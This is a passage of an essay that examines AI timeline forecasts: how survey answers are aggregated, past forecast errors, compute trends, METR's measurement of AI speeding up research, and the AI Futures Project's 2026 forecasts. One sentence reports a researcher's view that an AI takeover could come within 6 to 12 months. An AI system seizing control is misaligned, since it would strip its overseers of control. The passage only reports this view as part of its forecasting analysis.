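The forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explained that respondents give a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves, and both steps require judgement. In a simplified case, three researchers might give 2030, 2045 and 2120. The middle answer is 2045 and the average is 2065, a 20-year difference that is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

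The results of the newest round appear in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. One question asked when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median forecast in December 2024 was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026. The forecast was therefore 28 years too late, an error larger than any exact error in the table of older forecasts and in the opposite direction. The wait was less than two years instead of about 30, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait was 0.06.

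Todd, a writer on AI who sits on a forecasting panel, compared many other forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. In August 2025, he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting world events, did worst. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

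Todd chose which forecasts to examine and graded his own. Eighteen months is also a short period, in which one surprise can affect many questions. But the examples are varied enough to show that forecasts about AI do not always predict progress too early.

### Computing trends and expert opinion

Some people draw a different lesson from the history of neural networks. Researchers' opinions swung between enthusiasm and contempt, but the computing used in training kept growing and finally made the networks useful. On this view, a forecaster in 1999 should have ignored researchers' opinions and extrapolated the growth in computing.

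The line would indeed have been a better guide than acceptance rates at NIPS. But a forecast based on computing needs a second number, the amount of computing that a task requires, and people got that badly wrong. Dean's guess in 1990 was too low by a factor of about a million, which is about 20 doublings:

| Time for computing to double | Delay caused by a millionfold error |
|---|---|
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 40 years |
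| 20 months (training before 2010) | 33 years |
| 6 months (training after 2010) | 10 years |

Dean didn't have to wait 40 years, because companies began to buy far more chips, but he could not have predicted that from the graph.

The computing used to train AI systems began growing faster around 2010. At the earlier pace, training would have used about 150 times as much computing in 2022 as in 2010, but at the pace that Sevilla and colleagues found for the years after 2010, it used about 17 million times as much. A forecast based on the old trend would have been too low by a factor of more than 100,000. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns that extrapolation works only as long as the forces behind a trend stay the same. In this case, a new force appeared when companies found that spending more on training paid off.

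Armstrong and Sotala made a related distinction between "grind", which is progress that needs only work and money, and "insight", which is progress that needs new ideas. Project managers can predict grind reasonably well, but hardly anyone can say when a new idea will arrive. A forecast that AI will come when computers reach a certain speed is valid only if no new ideas are needed. Neural networks needed both grind and insight. AlexNet combined an old design with much faster hardware, but the rectified linear unit and later the transformer were new ideas that no one could have predicted from hardware trends.

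The claim that experts saw the rise too late is also only partly true. The specialists who lost interest around 2000 were late, but the experts on DARPA's panels had been early, and Hinton and LeCun were experts too. Experts disagree so widely that almost any outcome will prove some of them wrong.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published much shorter timelines on November 10, 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It defPines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

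Their most important evidence was a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. It found that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a combined test score before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the recent increase in speed. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 for AI's own effect follows almost directly:

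1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Both inputs are uncertain. METR got increases of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on its assumptions about how hard the tests are. If the 80% is right, AI's own effect then lies between 1.08 and 2.52, which would be anywhere from hardly noticeable to extraordinary. METR stressed that the 80% was a guess, and the public version of its study omits the evidence for its view that faster growth in computing didn't cause the change.

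Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn this into a date. "Research taste" is the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up of software research per point of model capability | July or December 2027 |
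| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, assuming a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates agree well, but several of the methods rely on reports and measurements from the same company over the same year. The three market forecasts of the early 1990s agreed for similar reasons. Other people who shortened their timelines that month were often reacting to METR's study too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also noted that many sceptics remained.

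Kappen and his co-authors explained that the market forecasts failed because forecasters had extended the steepest part of a surge. The same mistake is possible with the acceleration that METR measured, which is only about a year old. But sales of neural network products around 1990 consisted largely of tools for companies that wanted to experiment, so they could rise without any improvement in what the networks could do. METR measured test performance, which curiosity alone can't raise. Tests have other faults, as Sarma and colleagues pointed out, since leading ones often reach their ceiling within two years and their questions can leak into training data.

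The AI Futures Project also checks its forecasts, which the market researchers apparently did not. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They raised the figure to about 75% in July. They revised their forecasts in response. Early in the year, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

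The much larger change came less than three months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. This could mean that something unlikely happened, that METR's measurement is too high, or that the model was wrong. The group assumes the model was wrong and has begun to look for the reason. Saying so openly is good practice, but a method that has just failed badly is not a reliable guide to how much to correct the forecast.

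### Discounting short timelines

Although earlier forecasts were late, the older record gives no usable correction for such forecasts, because applying real past errors produces very different dates. The end of 2027 was a little over a year away when the group published. Multiplying that wait by Kurzweil's ratio of 1.3 gives the spring of 2028, and multiplying it by Stewart's 6.5 gives 2034. Adding Stewart's error of 22 years gives 2049. The ratio of 0.06 from the mathematics question gives early December 2026.

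Whether the old causes of delay still apply is a better guide to current forecasts than the length of the delay. Neural networks came late mainly because computers were too slow and labelled data were scarce. Companies now have computing power and money on a scale that forecasters in 1990 did not imagine, and they are forecasting improvements to systems that already exist. These differences are a good reason not to assume the same delay again.

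But people in 1988 didn't know what was missing either. DARPA's advisers expected a 100,000-fold gain in hardware within six years, and they worried more about funding than about finding enough photographs to train on. Today's systems could lack something equally important that nobody has identified. That possibility justifies a wider range of dates but not moving the whole range later, particularly when many forecasts since 2024 have underestimated the pace of progress.

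Forecasting one technology by analogy with another is a recognised method, and it can be made less arbitrary. The National Research Council describes a procedure by Green and Armstrong in which at least five experts each list as many similar cases as they can and rate how closely each resembles the one in question. An administrator then applies a rule fixed in advance, such as adopting the outcome of the closest match. Forecasting AI from neural networks alone, chosen after their outcome was known, follows none of these steps.

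### Use and capability

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made another argument for caution, that the use of a technology lags behind its capability because people and organisations change more slowly than software.

The history of neural networks supports this less than one might expect, because in speech recognition and translation most of the delay came before the technology worked well. Microsoft and Google adopted it soon afterwards. They could do so quickly because the networks fitted into products that people already used, and users did not have to reorganise their work to benefit.

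Work inside firms is a harder test. AI may speed up one task enormously, but the finished product often depends on many others.

A simple model of software development shows how much this can matter. Suppose writing code takes up a share *s* of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then become more frequent by a factor of

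1 / (1 − *s* + *s* / 2.8)

If *s* is 0.36, this equals about 1.3, so a 180% gain in coding speed would raise releases by only 30%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise them by 56%, because deciding what to build, checking it and getting it approved would still take 64% of the original time.

Some evidence suggests such a gap in practice. Eight in ten respondents to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) said that AI had made them more productive, but McKinsey found that AI's effect on companies remained concentrated. Todd noted that forecasters who expected little effect on economic output or employment by 2026 had been right.

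Revenue has grown much faster. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered extremely aggressive, forecast that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. So a lag in productivity statistics doesn't mean that customers are slow to buy.

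It also doesn't settle the dispute over short timelines, because the AI Futures Project's forecast is about research inside AI companies. These companies can use the models they build at once, without waiting for customers, regulators or another firm's purchasing department. They still have bottlenecks, such as the computing power needed for experiments, so faster coding alone would speed up research only to a limit, as in the model above. These forecasts therefore depend more on whether AI can also take over the other parts of the work, including choosing experiments, than on how fast ordinary businesses adopt it.
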